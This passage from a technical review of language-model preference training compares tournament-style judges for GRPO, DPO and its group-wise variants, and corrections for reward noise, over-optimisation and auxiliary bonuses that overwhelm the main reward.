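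A tournament can penalise a response for one narrow loss. Response D lost its first-round match by half a point, and since every first-round loser finishes in the bottom half, the update makes D less likely. If the judge had compared every pair, the same verdict would have decided only one of D's seven comparisons. Seeding reduces another risk, that good responses eliminate each other early.

### Repeated shuffled rounds

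Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, don't use seeds. They repeat a random knockout several times and add up the results.

1. Shuffle the eight responses and pair them off.
2. The judge picks a winner from each pair, which earns a point and advances.
3. Continue until one response remains. The champion has earned three points, the losing finalist two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the rest none.
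4. Repeat with a new shuffle, adding to the same totals.
5. Rescale the totals so that the best in the group is 1 and the worst is 0, add a point for following the required format, and pass the result to GRPO.

Each repeat takes seven calls. In another version, the judge reads four responses at a time and picks two, and the tournament ends when two remain. This version takes three calls per repeat.

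Repetition averages out the luck of the draw, but it doesn't produce evenly spaced rewards. With a consistent judge, the best response earns three points every time, while the second best averages only 1.43. If all the responses follow the format, the advantages after many repeats approach these values:

| True place | Evenly spaced places | Knockout in pairs | Knockout in fours |
|---|---|---|---|
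| 1 | 1.53 | 2.32 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

Comparing responses in pairs concentrates the reward on the winner, whose advantage of 2.32 is close to the maximum of 2.65 for a group of eight. One argument for ranks was that they prevent a single overrated response from receiving most of the reward, and pairwise comparison loses much of that protection. Comparing responses in fours spreads the reward more evenly but can't distinguish between the two best responses.

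### How much a cheaper tournament loses

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with five designs, using groups of eight. They scored each resulting model by its average win rate against reference answers from stronger commercial models on 250 travel-planning requests.

| Design | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 0 | 16.4% |
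| Comparison with the anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

A Swiss-system tournament pairs responses that have equal records and eliminates none of them. A double-elimination tournament eliminates a response after two losses.

The seeded knockout did about as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. But with 250 requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the results don't establish that the seeded knockout is better than double elimination or as good as comparing every pair. They do show that a model can learn a lot from only seven comparisons per group with an anchor.

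In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found little loss from skipping pairs. The judge compares each response with the current best, worst and median as soon as the policy finishes writing it, without waiting for the rest of the group. Because these opponents differ in strength, raw win rates would be unfair, so a Bradley-Terry model converts the results into rewards. A group of eight needs at most 18 judge calls. The trained policy averaged 53.9 on six benchmarks, mostly mathematics, versus 53.5 when the judge compared every pair. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on software agents, compares every pair in sets of up to four and uses a Swiss system for larger ones.

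### Judge noise within a group

*ArenaRL* uses tournaments to address a weakness of pointwise scores. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike, and a judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. When GRPO standardises these scores, it magnifies the remaining differences, including random ones.

To show this, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had the judge score one group of responses repeatedly. The scores for a single response varied about as much between repeats as the scores in a single round varied between responses. The variation between responses already includes the judge's noise, so if the two amounts of variation were equal, there would be no evidence of any real difference in quality. The measurement covers only one example query, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

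Ranking doesn't remove noise by itself. If eight responses are equally good, a seeded knockout still gives one of them an advantage of 1.53. A tournament helps if the judge can distinguish two responses more reliably when it compares them side by side, or if the extra calls average out some of its errors. Jia, Zhang and Jiang measured lower variance with joint ranking, which gives some support to the first possibility.

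Pointwise judges can also make finer distinctions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. Ties within groups of eight became less common in all eight settings. Policies trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, although the ratings weren't consistently more accurate than the true-or-false verdicts.

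### ArenaRL against pointwise training

For their main results, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used groups of 16 for travel planning and groups of eight for research. One travel task is to plan a two-day hiking trip for two people on 600 yuan each. The research tasks require web searches and a written report. Both ArenaRL and the GRPO baseline used Qwen3-Max as the judge. In the baseline, it scored only the final answers, but in ArenaRL it was also given the reasoning and tool calls.

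The baseline therefore differs in two ways. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) help to separate these differences by training policies on the same tasks with pairwise comparisons of final answers alone. The third and fourth rows below come from their experiments.

| Training | Travel: win rate | Research: win rate | Research: valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
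| GRPO, answers scored separately | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Answers compared with a random reference | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Answers compared in every pair | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL, whole responses | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

On travel planning, comparing answers in pairs accounts for 15.8 points of ArenaRL's 25.4-point lead over GRPO. Most of the remaining 9.6 points probably came from letting the judge see how the agent reached its answer, since the seeded knockout did no better than comparing all pairs in the earlier test.

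The research win rates count only valid outputs, so GRPO's 25.2% comes from 17 tasks. Counting a missing report as a loss would reduce it to about 4%, while ArenaRL would stay at 64%. The agents usually failed because they ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Much of ArenaRL's gain on research thus comes from learning to finish reports. A program can detect a missing report, so a baseline that gives missing reports a fixed penalty would show how much of this gain requires comparisons.

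A pointwise baseline with more judge calls is missing too. In ArenaFlow's measurements, a training step with eight queries and 16 responses to each had these costs:

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored separately | 128 | 0.29 million | 57 minutes |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 million | 76 minutes |
| Answers compared in every pair | 960 | 3.87 million | 122 minutes |

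With the tokens that ArenaRL used, the pointwise judge could have scored every answer five times. If random noise is the problem, the obvious remedy is to average those scores, which would cut the variance of the noise to a fifth. In experiments by Song and colleagues, averaging four pointwise scores did better than a pairwise judge with the same amount of computation.

The evaluation is only partly independent, because Qwen3-Max was both the training judge and one of the two evaluators. The reported win rates average its results with those of the other evaluator, Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with human ones and found 73.9% agreement, which they take as a sign that the gains don't simply reflect overfitting to the judge. That is reasonable for gains this large, but the figure doesn't show whether the evaluators tended to favour ArenaRL's responses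 in the 26% of verdicts where they disagreed with humans. Human win rates for each trained policy would show this directly.

*Reasoning Arena* has a cleaner evaluation because its benchmarks have checkable answers. It uses a judge only for groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, since ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal for them. The average score was 46.3 without a judge, 51.3 with a pointwise judge and 53.5 with comparisons of every pair. Both judges were given the full solution and the reference answer. However, the pointwise judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, with 1 for a completely correct solution, so most scores in a group of correct solutions would be equal. Adding a judge therefore raised the average by 5 points, and using comparisons accounts for at most another 2.2.

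### Tournament-GRPO and the luck of a single run

Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search the web and write long reports, generating eight responses per query. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged the responses against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for each query. The researchers tried comparing responses two or four at a time, with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8 repeats, for ten tournament settings in total. The same judge model then graded the trained policies on Deep Research Bench, a set of 100 difficult research tasks.

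| Reward | After first epoch | After second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response, GRPO | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Best of five pointwise methods | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| Every pair | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Average of the ten tournament settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Best of the ten tournament settings | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The untrained model scored 32.13. The best tournament led the all-pairs method by 6.0 points after the first epoch and 4.5 after the second, but the average tournament led by only about one point.

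The number of repeats had an erratic effect. With groups of four, the first-epoch scores for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 repeats were 48.8, 50.0, 42.6, 49.9 and 41.2. More repeats should make the ranking less noisy, so it's hard to see why three would be so much worse than two or four. Yang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the best design depends on the stage of training. Chance is a simpler explanation, because each result comes from a single training run. The ten first-epoch scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points. If all ten settings were equally good, the best would be expected to score about 6 points above the average by luck alone, and the actual best scored 5.1 points above it.

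The costs are also puzzling:

| Reward | Judge calls per query | Training time | First-epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 38.98 |
| Pairs, 1 repeat | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 |
| Pairs, 2 repeats | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.01 |
| Pairs, 3 repeats | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |
| Pairs, 4 repeats | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |

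A tournament with seven judge calls took five times as long as pointwise scoring with eight, but each further set of seven calls added only 3 to 5 hours, so judge calls can't explain most of the difference in time. When both used 28 calls, the tournament and the all-pairs method had almost the same first-epoch score.

A second judge strengthens the evidence that tournaments beat pointwise scoring. When Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the first-epoch policies, four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. One of the four had scored below all pairs with the original judge. Repeating the grading three times changed the scores very little, but this measures only grading noise, not variation between training runs. Both judges are Qwen models, so they may share some preferences.

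Tournaments also did better than pointwise GRPO when Qwen3-30B-A3B provided the training reward (55.8 against 47.7 for the best settings) and when the policy had 3 billion parameters (48.9 against 41.7). On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the differences were small. Four tournament settings scored from 51.1 to 52.5, comparing all pairs scored 51.7, and the best pointwise method scored 50.6. These results favour comparisons over single pointwise scores, but they don't establish that a tournament produces a better policy than comparing every pair.

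### Credit for single steps

A tournament gives a whole response one reward, even if the agent took ten steps and only two of them mattered. ArenaFlow extends ArenaRL by also asking the judge which steps helped the winner of each match. If $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, step $k$ gets

$$A_{i,k} = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_{i,k}$$

where $g_{i,k}$ runs from 0 to nearly 1 and depends on how often the judge credited that step, with later rounds counting for more. An advantage of 1.5 becomes about 3 for the most credited step and stays at 1.5 for a step that the judge never mentions. Below-average responses keep the same negative advantage at every step.

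The judge also records strategies that worked, and the system adds the most useful ones to later prompts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report a win rate of 55.4% on travel planning, against 35.9% for ArenaRL, when both started without fine-tuning on examples. Removing step credit lowered the win rate to 48.6%, and removing the stored strategies lowered it to 41.2%, so the strategies contributed more.

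Three human annotators labelled the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. The judge's choices had 82% precision and 77% recall against the majority labels. But step credit only ever increases positive advantages, so it also makes the updates larger. Giving the same total increase to randomly chosen steps would show how much of the 6.8-point gain depends on picking the right ones.

The win rate rose slightly, to 56.8%, when GPT-5 replaced Qwen3-Max as the training judge. GPT-5 wasn't used in the evaluation, so ArenaFlow's gain doesn't depend on training with one of the evaluators.

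### Over-optimisation remains untested

These experiments mostly show that comparisons help a policy learn when it learns little from pointwise scores. On travel planning, pointwise GRPO performed the same at the end of training as at the start. Preventing this failure to learn is different from preventing a decline after quality has peaked.

The pointwise run in *Tournament-GRPO* that fell from 38.60 to 32.14 looks more like over-optimisation, but confirming this would require evidence that its training reward kept rising. The tournament setting with the best first-epoch score, pairs with three repeats, also declined, from 52.28 to 47.81 in the second epoch. All three papers track progress by training step or epoch rather than by KL divergence, and ArenaFlow's training objective has no KL penalty.

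Tournaments could even make a shared bias more harmful late in training. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which adds an undeserved 0.3 points for a confident tone, makes no other errors. If response quality within a group has a standard deviation of 1 point, a confident answer beats an ordinary one 58% of the time. Once the policy has improved and that standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1, the confident answer wins 98% of the time and so keeps advancing through the rounds.

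## Learning from groups without scoring new responses

In the group methods described so far, the policy writes new responses during training and a reward model or judge scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps and fits the policy to comparisons that developers have already collected, so training is simpler and takes less compute. Later methods extend DPO from pairs of stored responses to larger groups.

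### The DPO loss

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is a constant for each prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Rafailov and colleagues therefore drop it and put the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$. The result is the policy's implicit reward, $\hat r$, and the loss is the ordinary reward-model loss applied to it:

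$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit lead is $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, which gives a predicted probability of only 53% that a labeller chooses the preferred response. For that prediction to reach 88%, training would have to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. With a small $\beta$, fitting the labels can therefore move the policy very far from the reference policy.

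### Over-optimisation in DPO

The original DPO paper reported a slight drop in performance in one experiment but did not establish whether this was over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$. Besides DPO, they tried IPO, which pulls the implicit lead towards a fixed target, and SLiC, which stops pushing the lead up once it reaches a margin. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset, during and after a single pass through the training data.

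With all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When $\beta$ was small, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the data, then declined as KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with a different model, Gemma2-2B, on dialogue data.

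The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data don't favour either. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, but the pattern recurs across many runs.

DPO has no separate proxy reward to monitor during training. The closest substitute is how often the implicit reward ranks the preferred response first. Within each model size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship with the win rate, and the training loss predicted the win rate no better. A developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality to decide when to stop training.

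### Responses that no comparison covers

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two stored responses a probability of 1%. One trained policy gives the preferred response 50% and the rejected one 0.5%. Another gives them 0.1% and 0.001%, and puts the remaining 99.9% on responses that no labeller has seen. Both policies make the preferred response 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss on this pair.

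Reward models have the same gap, but RLHF at least scores new responses, and a developer can lower those scores where the reward model is uncertain.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that $\beta$ doesn't close this gap. If every stored response appears in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough, the loss keeps falling as the probability of each rejected response approaches zero, as long as the preferred responses keep some probability above zero. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't prevent it.

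They also show where the probability can go, using a toy model that picks each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and labellers prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". DPO raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog" and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Once the scores of "cat" and "dog" have each moved by 3 points, the probability of "the cat sat" has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%, and that of "cat cat cat" has risen to 75%.

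Real language models take context into account, and a fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always harmful. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on those responses, so almost any movement away from that policy makes the responses less likely. In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates at first improved as this probability fell, and declined only later.

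Sampling new responses can catch some of these failures. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO at four KL coefficients from 0 to 1. With a low coefficient, DPO often broke the required output format on unfamiliar prompts. GRPO kept to the format because any response that broke it immediately received a reward of −1. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) also blames the reliance on stored responses. It proposes reweighting them to correct for the difference between the stored data and the current policy, but reweighting can't supply evidence about a response that is missing from the data.

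### Losses for lists and sets

Developers often have more than two stored responses to a prompt. If labellers have ranked them from best to worst, the Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to the whole list. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\hat r_j}}$$

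The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. As *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, $Z(x)$ cancels at every stage, and with two responses the loss is exactly DPO's.

Suppose the ranking is A, B, C and $\beta$ is 0.5. Compared with the reference policy, the current policy makes A four times as likely, B equally likely and C a quarter as likely. The values of $e^{\hat r}$ are then 2, 1 and 0.5. A comes first with probability $2/3.5 = 0.57$, and B then beats C with probability $1/1.5 = 0.67$. The full ranking has probability 0.38 and a loss of 0.97. Before training, all six orders were equally likely and the loss was 1.79.

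Full rankings are expensive to collect. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, only divide the responses into an accepted set $Y^+$ and a rejected set $Y^-$. Their method, originally called SWEPO, maximises the probability that a single choice from the whole group falls in the accepted set:

$$P(Y^+ \succ Y^-) = \frac{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} e^{\hat r(x,y)}}$$

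Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, instead compare the average implicit rewards of a preferred group $G_w$ and a rejected group $G_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{|G_w|}\sum_{y \in G_w} \hat r(x,y) - \frac{1}{|G_l|}\sum_{y \in G_l} \hat r(x,y)\right)$$

For the same three responses, the table shows how strongly each loss pushes each implicit reward up or down (the negative of the loss's derivative).

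| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, A over C | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Plackett-Luce, A over B over C | +0.43 | +0.05 | −0.48 |
| Sets, A and B over C | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Group averages, A and B over C | +0.13 | +0.13 | −0.26 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to zero. Raising or lowering all three implicit rewards by the same amount therefore leaves each loss unchanged. Group-wise losses cover more of the possible responses than DPO does, but like DPO they don't determine the total probability of the responses they leave out. Wang, Zhao and colleagues saw this problem when they trained a model to pick random numbers within a range. Without an extra term that directly raised the probability of the preferred answers, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) keeps a DPO-style group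 loss but has the policy generate new responses for verifiers to compare, so it loses DPO's advantage of not having to generate and score new responses during training.

The set loss pushes A twice as hard as B because the policy already favours A, even though both belong to the accepted set. The loss can approach zero even if B's probability falls to zero. Gupta and colleagues prove that the probabilities of rejected responses vanish at the loss's stationary points, and present this as an advantage. In DPO, the same property allows probability to move to unseen responses.

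### Results against pairwise DPO

Training on a full ranking doesn't necessarily work better than training on pairs. *LiPO* (2024) reports experiments in which the Plackett-Luce loss did no better than pairwise DPO, while a list loss that also used the size of the quality labels beat both. The paper attributes this to Plackett-Luce enforcing the order of the whole list regardless of how close the responses are in quality.

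Gupta and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on responses that GPT-4 had rated. They report win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and on Arena-Hard. The weighted version of their method gives more influence to responses whose scores are far from the group's mean.

| Loss | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
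| DPO | 16.6% | 12.7% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Sets | 18.4% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Weighted sets | 20.3% | 12.8% | 20.1% | 18.5% |

The gain on one benchmark nearly disappears on the other. In a second experiment, which used responses that instruction-tuned models had written themselves, the set loss beat DPO 49.0% to 40.3% on AlpacaEval with Llama 3. But the DPO figure came from an earlier paper, so the two methods may have used different reward models. A better comparison increased the number of responses per prompt from two, where the set loss is the same as DPO, to eight. Performance rose steadily, though larger groups also gave the policy more responses to learn from.

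The weighted version accepts every response that scores above the group's mean, which makes it vulnerable to the errors that ranks protect against. In the earlier group of eight, a spurious score of 6.0 raised the mean to 1.89, so only the response with that score would be accepted. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic bias in the scores could distort the sets. They also prove that using more responses reduces bias, but the proof assumes that the accepted responses are independent samples from the right distribution.

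Comparing group averages helps most when labels are noisy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues generated five responses per prompt with each of two Llama 3 models and labelled every response from the 70-billion-parameter model as better than every response from the 8-billion-parameter one. Many of these pairwise labels are wrong. If the larger model's responses are better by half a standard deviation on average, and quality is normally distributed, a single response from it is better than one from the smaller model 64% of the time, while the average quality of five responses is higher 79% of the time.

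With these labels, training on groups of two and three worked better than training on single pairs. When GPT-4o chose the better group instead, groups of two had at most a slight advantage and groups of three had none. The researchers treat GPT-4o's labels as noise-free, but GPT-4o also graded the policies in their tests of group size, so "noise-free" partly means agreement with the grader. Averaging also leaves any shared bias in place, such as a reward for length if the larger model always writes longer answers.

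Group comparisons can also express preferences that don't apply to any single response. For example, people can prefer an even spread of random digits without preferring any one digit. A model trained on such groups made more even choices than a DPO model on 80% of prompts.

Other methods for noisy labels keep the usual pairs or rankings but change how much they influence the policy. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses to estimate whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. If the policy has already learned a bias, the method could therefore treat labels that contradict that bias as wrong. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* guards against ranking errors by giving some weight to the worst-case order, which ranks the responses from lowest implicit reward to highest.

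The studies of the set loss and of group averages measured final quality, and in some cases diversity, but not over-optimisation. Gupta and colleagues retrained their models over three rounds with fresh responses, but scores rose each time, so the experiment never reached a point where they declined.

### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model without sampling new responses. They score stored responses once, in advance, and train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amounts:

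$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \hat r(x,y_1) + \hat r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

In this method, called reward-model distillation, if the reward model scores one response two points above another, the loss is smallest when the policy's implicit reward gap is also two points, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap. The loss still fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. A pessimistic version adds a penalty on $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which grows when the policy assigns little probability to responses that the reference policy often gives.

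With several reward models, the policy matches the one closest to its own implicit reward, while the penalty favours models that require little change from the reference policy. Fisch and colleagues derive this rule from maximising the policy's improvement under the least favourable reward model. Their proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid only if the set of reward models includes every weighted average of its members. If the set contains only two models, one scoring A a point above B and the other scoring B a point above A, the cautious choice is to keep the reference policy, but the rule selects the optimal policy for one of the two models.

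Their main experiment tests a shared bias instead of random noise. An "oracle" reward model relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries and later served as the gold reward. The researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across sets. When the longer summary won half the time or less, distillation gave a higher gold reward than DPO or IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

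The ensemble succeeded because its members disagreed about length. The researchers had trained them on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, so they had to know about the bias in advance. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. On dialogue data without an added bias, the five-model version beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. The main experiment used a validation set to choose which policies to report, so it shows what quality distillation can reach but doesn't test whether quality would have fallen with further training.

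## How group-wise training fails and what corrects it

Unlike DPO, group-wise training produces new responses and rewards at every step, so a developer has plenty to log. Most people look at the average reward first, but it stops being useful before the other measurements do.

### A reward curve that cannot move

When rewards come from ranks, every group has the same average reward. Zhang and colleagues' ArenaRL spaces rewards evenly from 1 for first place to 0 for last, so they always average 0.5. Without ties, the standard deviation is also fixed for a given group size, at 0.33 for a group of eight. Eight excellent essays and eight incoherent ones produce the same mean and standard deviation. Win rates within a group also average 0.5, because every win for one response is a loss for another. The average reward therefore stays flat during training whether the policy improves or declines.

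If the ranks come from a reward model's scores, the developer can log the scores before converting them. If a judge ranks responses directly, there are no scores to log, so the developer needs an outside comparison, such as comparing the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts with an earlier checkpoint's answers. The model used for comparison has to be about as strong as the policy. *QUEST* (2026), on training research agents, describes comparing the policy's reports with those of a stronger teacher model. The policy lost nearly every time early on, so the result was as uninformative as an average rank. A recent checkpoint is a better choice, but if the training judge picks the winners, the win rate still measures only that judge's preferences.

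In experiments on mathematics, Niu and colleagues put an absolute standard into the update by replacing the group's mean with a fixed baseline, which was 0.5 for ordinary GRPO. Performance dropped significantly, and accuracy declined late in training. On this evidence, an absolute measure should be logged but not used to compute the advantage.

### Noise in near-tied groups

Suppose a judge gives eight responses scores of 0.80, 0.81 and so on up to 0.87. Standardising these scores gives advantages from −1.53 to 1.53, the same as for a second group scored 1, 2 and so on up to 8. Ranking also gives both groups identical advantages. If the judge's score for the same response varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.02, noise makes up about three-quarters of the variance in the first group and less than 0.01% in the second. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues call the magnified differences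 an "illusory advantage".

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often this noise gives an advantage the wrong sign. Subtracting the group's mean barely reduces independent noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a response's true reward is $\Delta$ above the group's average, the chance that its advantage is positive is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

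where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the near-tied group, true quality has a standard deviation of only about 0.011. A response that far above average gets a negative advantage 28% of the time, and for responses closer to the average the sign is wrong even more often. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for the whole update: for a given amount of noise, halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the lower bound on the error in its gradient.

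A developer can detect the problem by logging the standard deviation of the raw scores in each group and comparing it with the standard deviation of repeated scores for one response. If the two are about equal, as in the example ArenaRL measured, the score differences within the group are mostly noise.

The simplest correction is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two common variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO omits the division, while DAPO filters out groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. DAPO's filter therefore does not help with groups whose scores are merely close.

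*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests omitting the division on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on creative writing in Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics, where rewards were 0 or 1, removing the division made little difference. Removing it also changes the size of the updates and the balance between reward and KL penalty, so noise may not explain the whole gain.

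The contrast with mathematics makes sense because fractional rewards can have an arbitrarily small standard deviation within a group. With 0/1 rewards, a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer always has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a recommender that earns, for each item, the share of people who named it. If one response names an item that one person in 40 chose and the rest of the group name items that nobody chose, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that response the same advantage as if all 40 had chosen its item. One run with such rewards diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled response length, and the paper treats the 40-fold magnification as a worst case. Dividing by the standard deviation of the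 whole batch was another fix.

Ranks need a different correction, because converting scores to ranks has already discarded the spread. The judge must be able to declare ties, and the developer must still stop standardising. Suppose a judge compares every pair in a group of eight responses and declares all but one of the comparisons a tie. The winner has a win rate of 0.57, the loser 0.43 and the rest 0.50. Standardising turns these into advantages of 2, −2 and 0, so winning one comparison gives a response a larger advantage than coming first in a full ranking would.

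Some methods look for a signal in tied groups. *ConRub-Med* (2026), on medical questions, uses pairwise comparisons to assign advantages when all eight responses have the same score. This produced a signal in 26, 27 and 37 tied groups over three epochs. Such comparisons help only if the judge can detect real differences that are not reflected in the scores. The training logs therefore record how often verdicts stay the same when the response order is reversed, which is a useful check for any pairwise judge.

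### Small bonuses that take over

A developer who adds a small bonus for brevity or format might expect a small weight to keep it harmless. Standardising can remove that weight. Suppose the reward is a main reward plus $\lambda b_i$, where $b_i$ is the bonus. If all the responses in a group have the same main reward, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(b_i - \bar b)}{\lambda s_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b}$$

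where $\bar b$ and $s_b$ are the bonus's mean and standard deviation. The weight cancels, as *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out. In a group of eight wrong answers of which only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of 2.65 whether the weight on brevity is 0.9 or 0.1.

This helps to explain the earlier experiments in which Li and colleagues rewarded both correct answers and answers under 200 tokens. Their correction, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), makes one reward the anchor and pays the bonus only when a response satisfies it:

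$$R = R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{bonus}}}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. The table shows the share of problems that the trained Qwen3 models solved within four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | Mean length, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
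| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 310 tokens |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 9 tokens |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 20.2% | 21.3% | 9 tokens |
| TAG | 45.3% | 58.1% | 175 tokens |

Omitting the division by the standard deviation didn't prevent the collapse when the weights were equal, so the cancelled weight isn't the only cause. The collapse also happens because being brief is easy, as described earlier. In another test, any negative number earned the second reward. With a weight of 0.1, that reward was harmless for the larger model but made the smaller one give negative answers 99.9% of the time. With TAG, both models gave negative answers only about as often as when trained on correctness alone. Developers should plot each reward separately to detect this kind of failure, because the total can rise while correctness collapses.

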